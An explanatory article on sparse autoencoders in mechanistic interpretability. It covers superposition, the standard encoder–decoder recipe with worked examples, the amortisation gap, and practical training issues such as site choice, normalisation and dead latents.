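# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting neural networks: the standard recipe, its use beyond language models, and the surveys

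## What problem are sparse autoencoders meant to solve?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the numbers a larger one computes internally. It rewrites each list of those numbers as a sum of a few patterns, chosen from thousands or even millions. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one thing a person could name, such as Arabic script or a legal citation. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its outputs. Sparse autoencoders became popular in 2023 through two studies of small language models, though the main idea comes from vision research of the 1990s.

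People need such a method because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. Engineers choose the general layout, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts a very large number of internal settings, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nothing inside the network is labeled, so anyone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer, or how it might behave in an untested situation, must first find out what its internal numbers represent.

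### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple function, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit that produces one of these outputs is a neuron. The activation is the whole list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one piece of input, which in a language model is a token (a word or a fragment of one). An activation with d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, with each neuron as one axis.

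Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention blocks and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks contain the neurons. Both read from a running sum, called the residual stream, and add their results to it. The stream's coordinates are not neurons in the strict sense, because no function acts on them one at a time. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and have the same model with different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for places where a function such as a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

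Many neurons have no single description, which makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. The obvious method is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron and see what they have in common. This sometimes works. Image models, for example, have neurons that respond to curves and little else. OpenAI tried the idea on language models by having GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in the older GPT-2, and *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) places that effort at the start of the field's recent history. But *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, while those that respond to a single thing are called monosemantic.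 Through 2023 most people in the field took polysemantic neurons as a reason to look for a better unit to interpret, although some researchers argued in 2026 that neurons are interpretable after all.

### More directions than dimensions

The better unit, on the view behind sparse autoencoders, is a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any axis. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature, that is, each property of the input it keeps track of, by one fixed direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of the directions for the features present:

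x ≈ a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

Here gᵢ is the direction for feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. The features may be very complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be this simple.

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. Elhage and colleagues cite this result, though they note that it has critics. They also argue that linearity should be expected in general because a network consists mostly of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a direction in a single step. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) find that some concepts, such as the days of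 the week, are laid out along curves, so the hypothesis is too simple for them.

If features are directions at right angles to one another, changing one does not affect the readings of the others, but a layer with d dimensions can hold at most d such features. The number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles, however, grows exponentially with d. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use slightly overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions.

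Five features can be represented in two dimensions by arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the other four arrows should be 0, but they are 0.31 along the two neighbouring arrows, 72 degrees away, and −0.81 along the two far ones. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU removes the negative readings and a modest threshold removes the positive ones, so the arrangement works as long as only one feature is present at a time. If two features whose arrows are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the arrow between them, with length 0.62. This is the same activation that the middle feature would produce alone at strength 0.62, so the two cases can't be distinguished.

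Superposition helps only when features are rare enough that they are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training very small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

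It is harder to establish whether large networks do the same, and "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it "very unclear" what to generalise from its toy models. It argues that the predictions fit earlier observations of real networks. For instance, the image classifier InceptionV1 has a larger share of polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which detect more specific and so presumably rarer things.

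Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues first tried to prevent polysemanticity by training language models in which very few neurons could be active at once, but the neurons still came out polysemantic. A simple example shows why. Suppose that one on-off neuron has to help predict the next token, and that there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model gets A right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors a neuron that fires in both contexts. Its output doesn't distinguish A from B, so no later analysis of that output can recover the difference. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the mixing caused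 by superposition, where the separate features can still be recovered.

### What "disentangled" means

Researchers often call this recovery "disentangling" features. It converts an activation in which every coordinate mixes many features into a longer list of numbers in which each entry ideally represents one feature. This does not change the network being studied.

An older line of research used the same word for a different aim, which was to train a model whose own coordinates would each follow one factor behind the data. For pictures of simple objects, one coordinate would track position and another colour. The usual tool was the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. Elhage and colleagues observe that such work often assumes that a few important factors explain the data, whereas superposition involves very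 many features, each rare and individually unimportant.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that disentangled factors can't be learned without labels unless one builds in assumptions about both the model and the data. This limit on the older project matters for the newer one too. For example, if two independent quantities follow the same bell curve, many samples plotted together form a round cloud. Turning the axes by 45 degrees leaves the cloud looking the same, but each new coordinate mixes both quantities, so a method given only the cloud can't tell the true axes from the turned ones. The theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution (technically, one with a density), infinitely many re-codings mix every factor into every coordinate while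 leaving the distribution unchanged.

Their experiments supported this conclusion. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven data sets, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The random start and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. They also did not find that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, which had been one of the main reasons for wanting them.

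Sparse autoencoders get past the theorem by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few of the features a network can represent are present in any one input. In the two-quantity example, if at most one quantity is usually non-zero, the points form a cross instead of a round cloud. With axes turned by 45 degrees, nearly every point needs two non-zero numbers instead of one, so a preference for few non-zero numbers selects the original axes. Assuming that features mix linearly also helps. Locatello and colleagues point out that independent sources are recoverable when they are non-Gaussian and mixed linearly, and that comparable results generally fail for nonlinear mixtures.

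The assumption may still be false for a given network. If a feature is present in most inputs, or lies on a curve, the sparsest description of an activation may not be the one the network uses.

### From sparse coding to language models

The assumption came from research on vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to short edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten nature photographs and used an algorithm to learn 192 patterns that could be combined to rebuild the patches. The algorithm minimised the squared error ‖x − Dz‖² plus a penalty on the entries of z, weighted by a constant λ, where x is a patch, D is the matrix whose columns are the patterns, and z lists how much of each pattern the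 patch uses. One penalty they tried was the sum of absolute values, ‖z‖₁, which gives the same objective that the standard sparse autoencoder uses today.

After training on about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns were localised edges much like those the cells respond to most strongly. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation without favouring sparsity, gives patterns spread across the whole patch. When tested on artificial images made from known sparse parts, the algorithm recovered those parts. Later work on language models can seldom run such a test. The following year, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied the case where the patterns outnumber the effective dimensions of the input, which superposition would later make important.

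Language researchers then borrowed the technique to make word embeddings easier to interpret. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues turned embeddings of 300 numbers into lists of 3,000, more than 90% of them zero. To test whether the new dimensions were meaningful to people, they showed judges four words that score high on one dimension together with an intruder, as in "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". The judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original embeddings and 71% with the sparse ones, compared with 20% by guessing. *SPINE* (2017) used an autoencoder for the same purpose.

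Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, moved on to whole sentences and found, among others, a dimension for image captions describing one thing lying on another. They also found that the sparse embeddings did worse than the dense ones on many practical tasks.

In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a transformer language model. In 2022, after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the AI Alignment Forum that proposed using sparse autoencoders to take features out of superposition. Olshausen and Field had solved a new optimisation problem for every image to find z. An autoencoder instead learns a second set of weights, the encoder, that computes z in one pass, which makes it practical to process billions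 of activations.

Sharkey's report led directly to the first of the two founding studies, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023). They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models whose streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single graphics card. They called the autoencoder's hidden units "features", but "latents" is safer because it leaves open whether a unit matches anything the network really represents.

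To score each latent, the researchers had GPT-4 describe it from texts that activate it, then had a second model predict its values on other text from the description alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. On average, the latents scored far above the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions and principal components, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, independent component analysis, a much older method, did about as well, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage over the alternatives. Scores also varied widely between latents. The first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

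A second experiment tested whether changing latents changes the model's predictions in the expected way. The model completes sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where an earlier clause has mentioned Alice and Bob. Cunningham and colleagues overwrote latents, a few at a time, with the values they take when the text has Vanessa in place of Bob, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa text. They needed fewer edits with latents than with principal components. This is better evidence than the descriptions because it tests how the model uses these directions, but it covers only one well-studied task. The reconstructions also lost a good deal of information. Substituting them for the real activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, from 25 to 40.

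Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* a few weeks later, in October. Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model much more closely, a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. One author rated latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. The rated samples covered the whole range of activity, because many polysemantic neurons look interpretable if one inspects only their strongest responses. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not even guess at an interpretation.

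Their most carefully tested example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When they set the latent to a high value, the model began to produce Arabic script. No neuron matches the latent; the most similar one responds to a mixture of languages other than English. They acknowledge that they hand-picked these example latents because they were easy to check, and they use blind ratings to assess the rest.

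They also considered whether the latents might reflect patterns in the text rather than the model. As a control, they randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. This dictionary contained many latents for single tokens and others that they could not sensibly describe. They concluded that training had given the activations richer structure than the text alone supplies.

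Bricken and colleagues felt least able to say how much of the layer the 4,096 latents account for. When they replaced the layer's real activations with reconstructions, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and the largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. On this scale, 0% is the performance of the model with the layer's output deleted. They advised reading both figures "with a significant grain of salt" because they expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further gain would take more latents than the one before. They also suspected that some of their latents were still polysemantic at low levels of activity.

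## What does the standard recipe compute?

The two founding studies of 2023 trained nearly the same small network, and their design has become the standard recipe. Its encoder turns an activation x, a list of d numbers, into a code z, a longer list of m numbers that are mostly zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the activation from the code alone:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = Dz + b_dec

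W_enc is a table of weights with one row per latent and one column per number in x. To compute z_j, the value of latent j, the encoder multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in row j, adds up the products, and adds the latent's bias, entry j of b_enc. The ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero. If the bias is −0.3, the latent is active only when the weighted sum exceeds 0.3.

The dictionary D has one column per latent. Column d_j is the direction that latent j contributes, so the reconstruction is b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m. The decoder bias b_dec is a fixed starting point that the latents add to. Many versions also subtract b_dec from x before encoding, but this doesn't change what the network can compute, because b_enc can absorb the change. The 4,096-latent dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on 512 neurons has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers,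 nearly all of them in W_enc and D.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the average, over many activations, of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty. Because the ReLU leaves no negative values, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values, and λ is a positive number that the researcher picks in advance. Penalizing the number of active latents would be closer to the real aim, but that number changes only in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training.

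Both terms are necessary. Without the reconstruction error, a code of all zeros minimises the loss for every input, and the autoencoder learns nothing. Without the penalty, the autoencoder can copy its input. With 2d latents, it can use two for each coordinate of x, one reading the coordinate and the other reading its negative. The ReLU passes whichever is positive, and the decoder restores the sign. Reconstruction is then perfect, but the latents are just the original coordinates split into positive and negative parts, and any rotated set of axes would work equally well. Shu and colleagues describe this failure as memorising the training data, but copying is the more accurate word, since the same method also works on activations that were never in the training data.

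λ sets how much accuracy a latent must add to be worth activating. Suppose that x is a single unit-length direction d_j at strength a, and that only latent j is relevant. The loss is (a − z_j)² + λz_j, which is lowest at z_j = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. So raising λ leaves fewer latents active, but it drops faint features and makes the reconstruction less accurate. The penalty also makes this latent too small by λ/2 when it is active, an effect called shrinkage that later versions try to remove. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) reports a run with 16,896 latents on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 and λ = 0.0001, in which about 36 latents were active per token. The same λ could give a very different result on another model, because the error grows with the square of the activations' scale while the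 penalty grows only in proportion to it.

### Why decoder columns have unit length

As written, the loss has a loophole. Latent j contributes d_j z_j to the reconstruction, and for any positive number c,

d_j z_j = (c d_j)(z_j/c)

If a latent's value becomes ten times smaller and its decoder column ten times longer, the reconstruction stays the same and that latent's penalty falls by 90%. Training could repeat this until the penalty was close to zero, without switching off any latents.

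Researchers close the loophole by fixing every column of D at length 1. Some only cap the length at 1, which has the same effect because a shorter column needs a larger z_j, and that increases the penalty. The rule also makes codes easier to read, since z_j is then the distance by which latent j moves the reconstruction. The encoder's rows need no such rule because their scale affects z_j itself, which the loss already controls.

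### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows what the recipe gets right and where it fails. Take three directions of length 1 in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If the encoder weights equal the directions, as one of the founding studies required, and all biases are zero, each latent measures how far x extends along its direction.

For x = 2d₁, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into the correct code, (2, 0, 0). Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount c to every latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so (2 + c, c, c) reconstructs x equally well for any c ≥ 0. These codes all have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty, λ(2 + 3c), is smallest at c = 0.

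When x = d₁ + d₂, latents 1 and 2 should both be 1. But d₁ and d₂ point partly away from each other, so each subtracts 0.5 from the other's latent, and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). This is the interference that comes with superposition. The reconstruction is half of x, and since x has length 1, the squared error is 0.25. If the features have unequal strengths, the weaker one's latent can drop to 0.

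| Input | Encoder's code | Correct code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| d₁ + d₂ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0.25 |
| d₁ + 2d₂ | (0, 1.5, 0) | (1, 2, 0) | 0.75 |

Doubling the encoder's weights corrects the code for d₁ + d₂ but changes the code for 2d₁ to (4, 0, 0). Multiplying the original weights by 2/3 and setting every bias to 2/3 gives the right code for 2d₁ and for any two features at strength 1. But the code for d₁ alone becomes (4/3, 1/3, 1/3), which reconstructs d₁ perfectly even though it has nonzero values for two absent features.

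No encoder of this form reads every pair correctly. Suppose latent 1 had weights and a bias that always worked. It would have to return a on the input a·d₁ + t·d₂ for every strength t of the other feature, so its weighted sum would have to be zero on d₂, and by the same argument on d₃. But d₁ = −d₂ − d₃, so the weighted sum would also be zero on d₁, and latent 1 could not respond to its own feature.

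Every point in the plane lies between two of the three directions, and its correct code is the only one that uses just those two. If x = (p, q), the correct value for latent 1 is ReLU(p + |q|/√3). A single weighted sum can't compute the absolute value, but an encoder with one more layer could compute it as ReLU(q) + ReLU(−q).

### The gap between the encoder and the best code

Olshausen and Field's sparse coding had no encoder and searched for the best code for each input separately. A common search procedure holds D fixed, starts with an all-zero code and repeats the same update. Each update subtracts the current reconstruction from x, takes the dot product of the remainder with each direction, and adds the results to the corresponding entries of the code. It then subtracts λ/2 from each entry and sets any negative entry to zero.

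With λ close to zero, the search for the code of x = d₁ + d₂ gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.75, 0.75, 0), (0.875, 0.875, 0) and so on, approaching (1, 1, 0). The first of these is the encoder's output, so in this example the encoder performs only one step of the search. The later steps correct for overlap because each one updates the code using only the part of x that the code does not yet reconstruct.

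Statisticians call the encoder's shortcut amortised inference, because the computation used to train it once is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the extra loss from this shortcut, which is the loss at the encoder's code minus the lowest loss possible with the same dictionary. With λ = 0.1, the encoder's code for d₁ + d₂ has a loss of 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. The best code is slightly shrunken, at (0.9, 0.9, 0), and has a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. The gap for this input is 0.16.

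O'Neill and colleagues proved that if features are in superposition and two or more can be active at once, no one-layer encoder can recover every sparse code exactly, even in cases where an ideal search would. This is a worst-case result, so it shows that some codes will be wrong, but not how many or by how much.

Replacing the ReLU doesn't help if each latent still depends on one weighted sum. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for features that are either on or off, with random noise added. When two directions are neither parallel nor at right angles, no function of a single weighted sum gives the exact probability that a feature is present. They illustrate the missing ability with a wet lawn, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the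 sprinkler less likely, because rain already explains the wet lawn. Fixed weights can't capture how the importance of one piece of evidence depends on the rest.

Three directions in a plane overlap far more than most directions in a large model. If the directions in a 768-dimensional layer were random, a typical pair would overlap by about 0.036. With 36 equally strong latents active, these overlaps would add an error of roughly 0.2 to each reading, where a feature that is present should read 1. A threshold can remove much of this error. Related features are harder to handle because their directions may overlap much more than random ones. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out that theory guarantees one-step reading only when all overlaps are small. On images of handwritten digits, they found that autoencoders that read in one step learned directions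 with less overlap than an autoencoder that selects its latents one at a time. So the encoder's limits seem to affect both which dictionary training finds and how accurately the encoder reads it.

### What happens when researchers close the gap

*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) attributes several known faults to the encoder's shortcut. Dead latents never or almost never become active. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one already carries its content. Sun and colleagues found that stronger sparsity usually made several such faults worse together. They then compared the ordinary encoder with a few search steps starting from the encoder's code, and with a full search for each input. They report that relying less on the encoder reduced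 the faults considerably.

Some of the detailed figures come from a machine-written summary of *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* and should be treated with caution. For one variant of the autoencoder trained on Pythia, extra search steps cut the normalised reconstruction error from 1.499 to 0.087, the share of dead latents from 31% to 2%, and an absorption score from 0.225 to 0.134. But an error above 1 normally means that the reconstruction is worse than guessing the average activation every time. The ordinary encoder was hardly working, so almost any correction would have helped. In another variant, going from 5 steps to 50 cut the error by a factor of ten, while absorption rose slightly, from 0.110 to 0.121. According to the same summary, the average gap also shrank during training while the faults grew worse, which counts somewhat against the idea that the gap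 causes them.

Vafaii and colleagues describe the results of Sun and colleagues as mixed. In one variant, the extra steps improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well the latents predicted labelled concepts. A full search for each input made splitting worse in one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, and produced more dead latents in a standard autoencoder for Pythia. But interventions on Pythia generally scored higher with the improved codes. Sun and colleagues also built a compromise that uses separate encoders for different groups of latents. It removed dead latents on Gemma, but its latents predicted labelled concepts less well than the standard recipe's.

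A likely reason for such uneven results is that a better search can't make up for a poor dictionary. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on artificial data with known features. Searching with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly, even with 10,000 of them. Searching with a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder did little better than the autoencoder's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were wrong. In the abstract printed in the conference proceedings, they had instead concluded that a per-input search helps substantially even with an autoencoder's dictionary. The updated full text is the better guide because it describes the experiments behind the later view.

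If the dictionary is the main problem, the search should help most when researchers also use it during training. There is some evidence for this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used classical dictionary learning, which searches for each code during training, to learn 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers trained on the resulting codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text-sorting tasks, compared with 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. Vafaii and colleagues combined a ten-step search with a new learning rule that learns rare features faster. With 524,288 latents on the same model, the best single latent for a concept identified it with 78.9% accuracy on average, compared with 77.4% for the best one-pass autoencoder they trained. On a test of changing one attribute of an entity without changing the others, their method scored 0.827, compared with 0.748. Another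 search-based method did worse than the one-pass autoencoders on both tests, so the learning rule probably accounts for much of the improvement.

These methods need more computation for every activation. A deeper encoder can narrow the gap with less computation, and the three-direction example suggests that one extra layer can be enough. O'Neill and colleagues tried this on GPT-2. They tested 500 latents from each method with GPT-4o, using the same kind of describe-and-predict test as Cunningham and colleagues. The median score was 0.83 with the deeper encoder and about 0.6 with both the standard encoder and a per-input search. They acknowledge that they had not tuned the search well, and they don't explain why the deeper encoder scored higher.

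Another reason to keep the encoder simple is that a more powerful one might extract features that the model itself does not use, as Bricken and colleagues worried. Like a simple encoder, the model's next layer has to read its input through weighted sums and simple functions, so it may be unable to use a feature that only an elaborate search can find. O'Neill and colleagues reply that many rounds of computation produce these activations, and that limiting the encoder to a single layer is too strict. Their argument explains why a feature might be hard to extract, but it doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

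Even a perfect search finds only the code with the lowest loss, and Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that this code may not list the intended features. Suppose we add a fourth latent to the example, with direction d₁ + d₂, which happens to have length 1. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, two codes reconstruct the activation exactly: (1, 1, 0, 0), with a penalty of 2λ, and (0, 0, 0, 1), with a penalty of λ. The search picks the second code because its penalty is lower, so latents 1 and 2 are both inactive even though their features are present.

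## How is a dictionary trained in practice, and what does it cost?

People still use the recipe despite its faults, partly because training a single dictionary takes little computation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on layer 12 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B to compare ordinary dictionaries with partly random ones. The residual stream there has 2,304 dimensions, so an expansion factor of 32 gave each dictionary 73,728 latents and about 340 million weights. Each run used 500 million tokens of web text in batches of about 4,100, or roughly 122,000 updates, and took about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. The largest projects follow nearly the same steps with thousands of times more computation.

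### Choosing a layer and a site

Researchers usually train a dictionary on one of three sites in a layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block, or the residual stream after both. Those who train only one dictionary mostly pick the residual stream. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model, gives two reasons for this choice. The stream has fewer dimensions than the MLP's layer of neurons, so training takes less compute. Using the stream should also help with features that several layers build jointly, because one layer's output contains only part of such a feature, while the stream contains the sum.

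They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a later layer, five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. They wanted a late layer with many features, but not one so late that it was specialised for predicting the next token.

Results differ on which site scores best. At Google DeepMind, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained dictionaries at all three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing an attention or MLP output. They suspect this is because each block adds only a little to the stream, so even a large error in one block's output is a small error in the total. But He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*,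 covered the same three sites in every layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found that the residual-stream dictionaries generally did best, on this measure as well as others. It makes more sense to choose the site by the research question. Attention outputs are suited to studying what one block moves between tokens, and the residual stream to studying everything available at a given depth.

### Preparing the activations

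The next step is to run the model on a large body of text, preferably similar to its training data, and collect the activations. Most teams leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a document. They cut the text into pieces of fixed length, such as 512 tokens in the small Gemma run and 1,024 for Llama Scope. Gao and colleagues used only 64, which they acknowledge may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

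Researchers shuffle activations because those from the same document resemble one another, and a batch taken in reading order would have little variety. Shuffling is hard because activations take up so much space. A token of text takes 2 bytes, while its activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and takes about 8,000 bytes. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from a single site in the model fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes in total and shuffled it in groups of about a million activations. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again.

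For Llama Scope, He and colleagues avoided storing activations by generating them during training. The language model fills a buffer in memory, and the autoencoder trains on random draws from it. Once half the buffer is used up, the model refills it and the program shuffles it again. With this method, one A100 can train a dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter model, but training a second dictionary for the same site requires generating the same activations again.

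Before training, researchers also normalise the activations. Typical lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a λ that works in one place would fail in another. Most teams multiply every activation by one fixed number s, chosen so that the average squared length is 1 or d. They can undo this afterwards. For positive s,

ReLU(W_enc(sx) + b_enc) = s · ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc/s)

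so dividing both trained biases by s gives an autoencoder that works on the original activations. Gao and colleagues instead scaled each activation separately to length 1, which gives every token equal weight. No single correction to the finished weights can undo that, so their dictionaries need normalised inputs whenever someone uses them.

### Setting the size and starting the run

Researchers must also decide how many latents to have and how many should be active at once. With the standard recipe, they can reach a target number of active latents (L0) only by trying different values of λ. Later versions control L0 more directly, either by keeping only the k largest latents (TopK) or by giving each latent its own threshold (JumpReLU). Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders at five L0 levels, from 80 to 320.

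Reconstruction error is a poor guide to choosing the number of latents or how many should be active, since increasing either tends to reduce it. Gao and colleagues point out that with unlimited latents, a dictionary could have one for every possible activation and reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent, but it would reveal nothing about the model's structure.

The decoder columns start as random vectors of length 1. Most recent projects then copy each column into the matching row of the encoder, so each latent initially detects the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. The two can diverge during training. On GPT-2, this initialization substantially reduced the final error.

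Introducing sparsity gradually also helps. For Gemma Scope, λ rose from zero over the first 10,000 updates. For Llama Scope, the number of active latents fell from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of training. In a comparison run with 50 active latents throughout, some latents did not become active until about a third of the way through, but the final error was the same.

### Why latents die and how researchers revive them

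A latent can become permanently inactive because training updates each weight according to how the loss would respond to a small change in it. If a latent is zero for some input, and not right at its threshold, a small change in its encoder weights leaves it at zero. Changing its decoder column has no effect because the column is multiplied by zero. That input therefore contributes nothing to the latent's updates. If an update leaves the latent inactive on every input, nothing in the standard loss reactivates it. A TopK latent that never ranks among the k largest has the same problem.

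A larger share of latents die as dictionaries grow. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. By the end of training, about 2% of latents were dead in the 1-million-latent dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. The largest had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about 4.3 times as many live ones. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no steps to prevent it.

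Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents in 2023 by resampling, which means restarting them at intervals. They assigned each dead latent an activation that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, favouring the worst cases, and pointed the latent's encoder weights and decoder column along that activation. They kept the new encoder weights small at first so that the restarted latent would not disrupt the others.

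Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss, which works continuously. For each input, it takes the error that the live latents leave, e = x − x̂, and has the dead latents with the highest readings, typically 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction ê of that error. The training loss becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. Dead latents now receive corrections that turn them towards whatever the live ones miss. This adds about 10% to the cost of training. With the auxiliary loss and the matched start, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their GPT-4 dictionary were dead at the end.

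Resampling may work as well at smaller scales. Gao and colleagues resampled dead latents four times in the older-style autoencoders they trained on GPT-2 for comparison, and these generally ended up with no more dead latents than the team's own design. Llama Scope used neither method, since dead latents were rarely a problem with at most 131,072 latents and a gradual start to training.

Reported rates of dead latents are hard to compare because the definitions differ. For GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent counted as dead if it was inactive over 10 million tokens. Llama Scope counted a latent as inactive after only 100,000 tokens without activation, and considered it satisfactory if about 10% were inactive. A latent that activates about once in a million tokens would almost always count as alive by the first definition, but as inactive about nine times in ten by the second.

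### Deciding which version to keep

There is no agreed rule for when to stop training or which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to keep. Lieberum and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on how to measure a dictionary's quality. Templeton and colleagues relied on the training loss at a fixed λ because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence it was the best measure. The Llama Scope team also checked how often latents were active, aiming for fewer than 2% to be active on more than a tenth of tokens. Gao and colleagues kept a running average of the weights, which made the result slightly less sensitive to the size of the updates.

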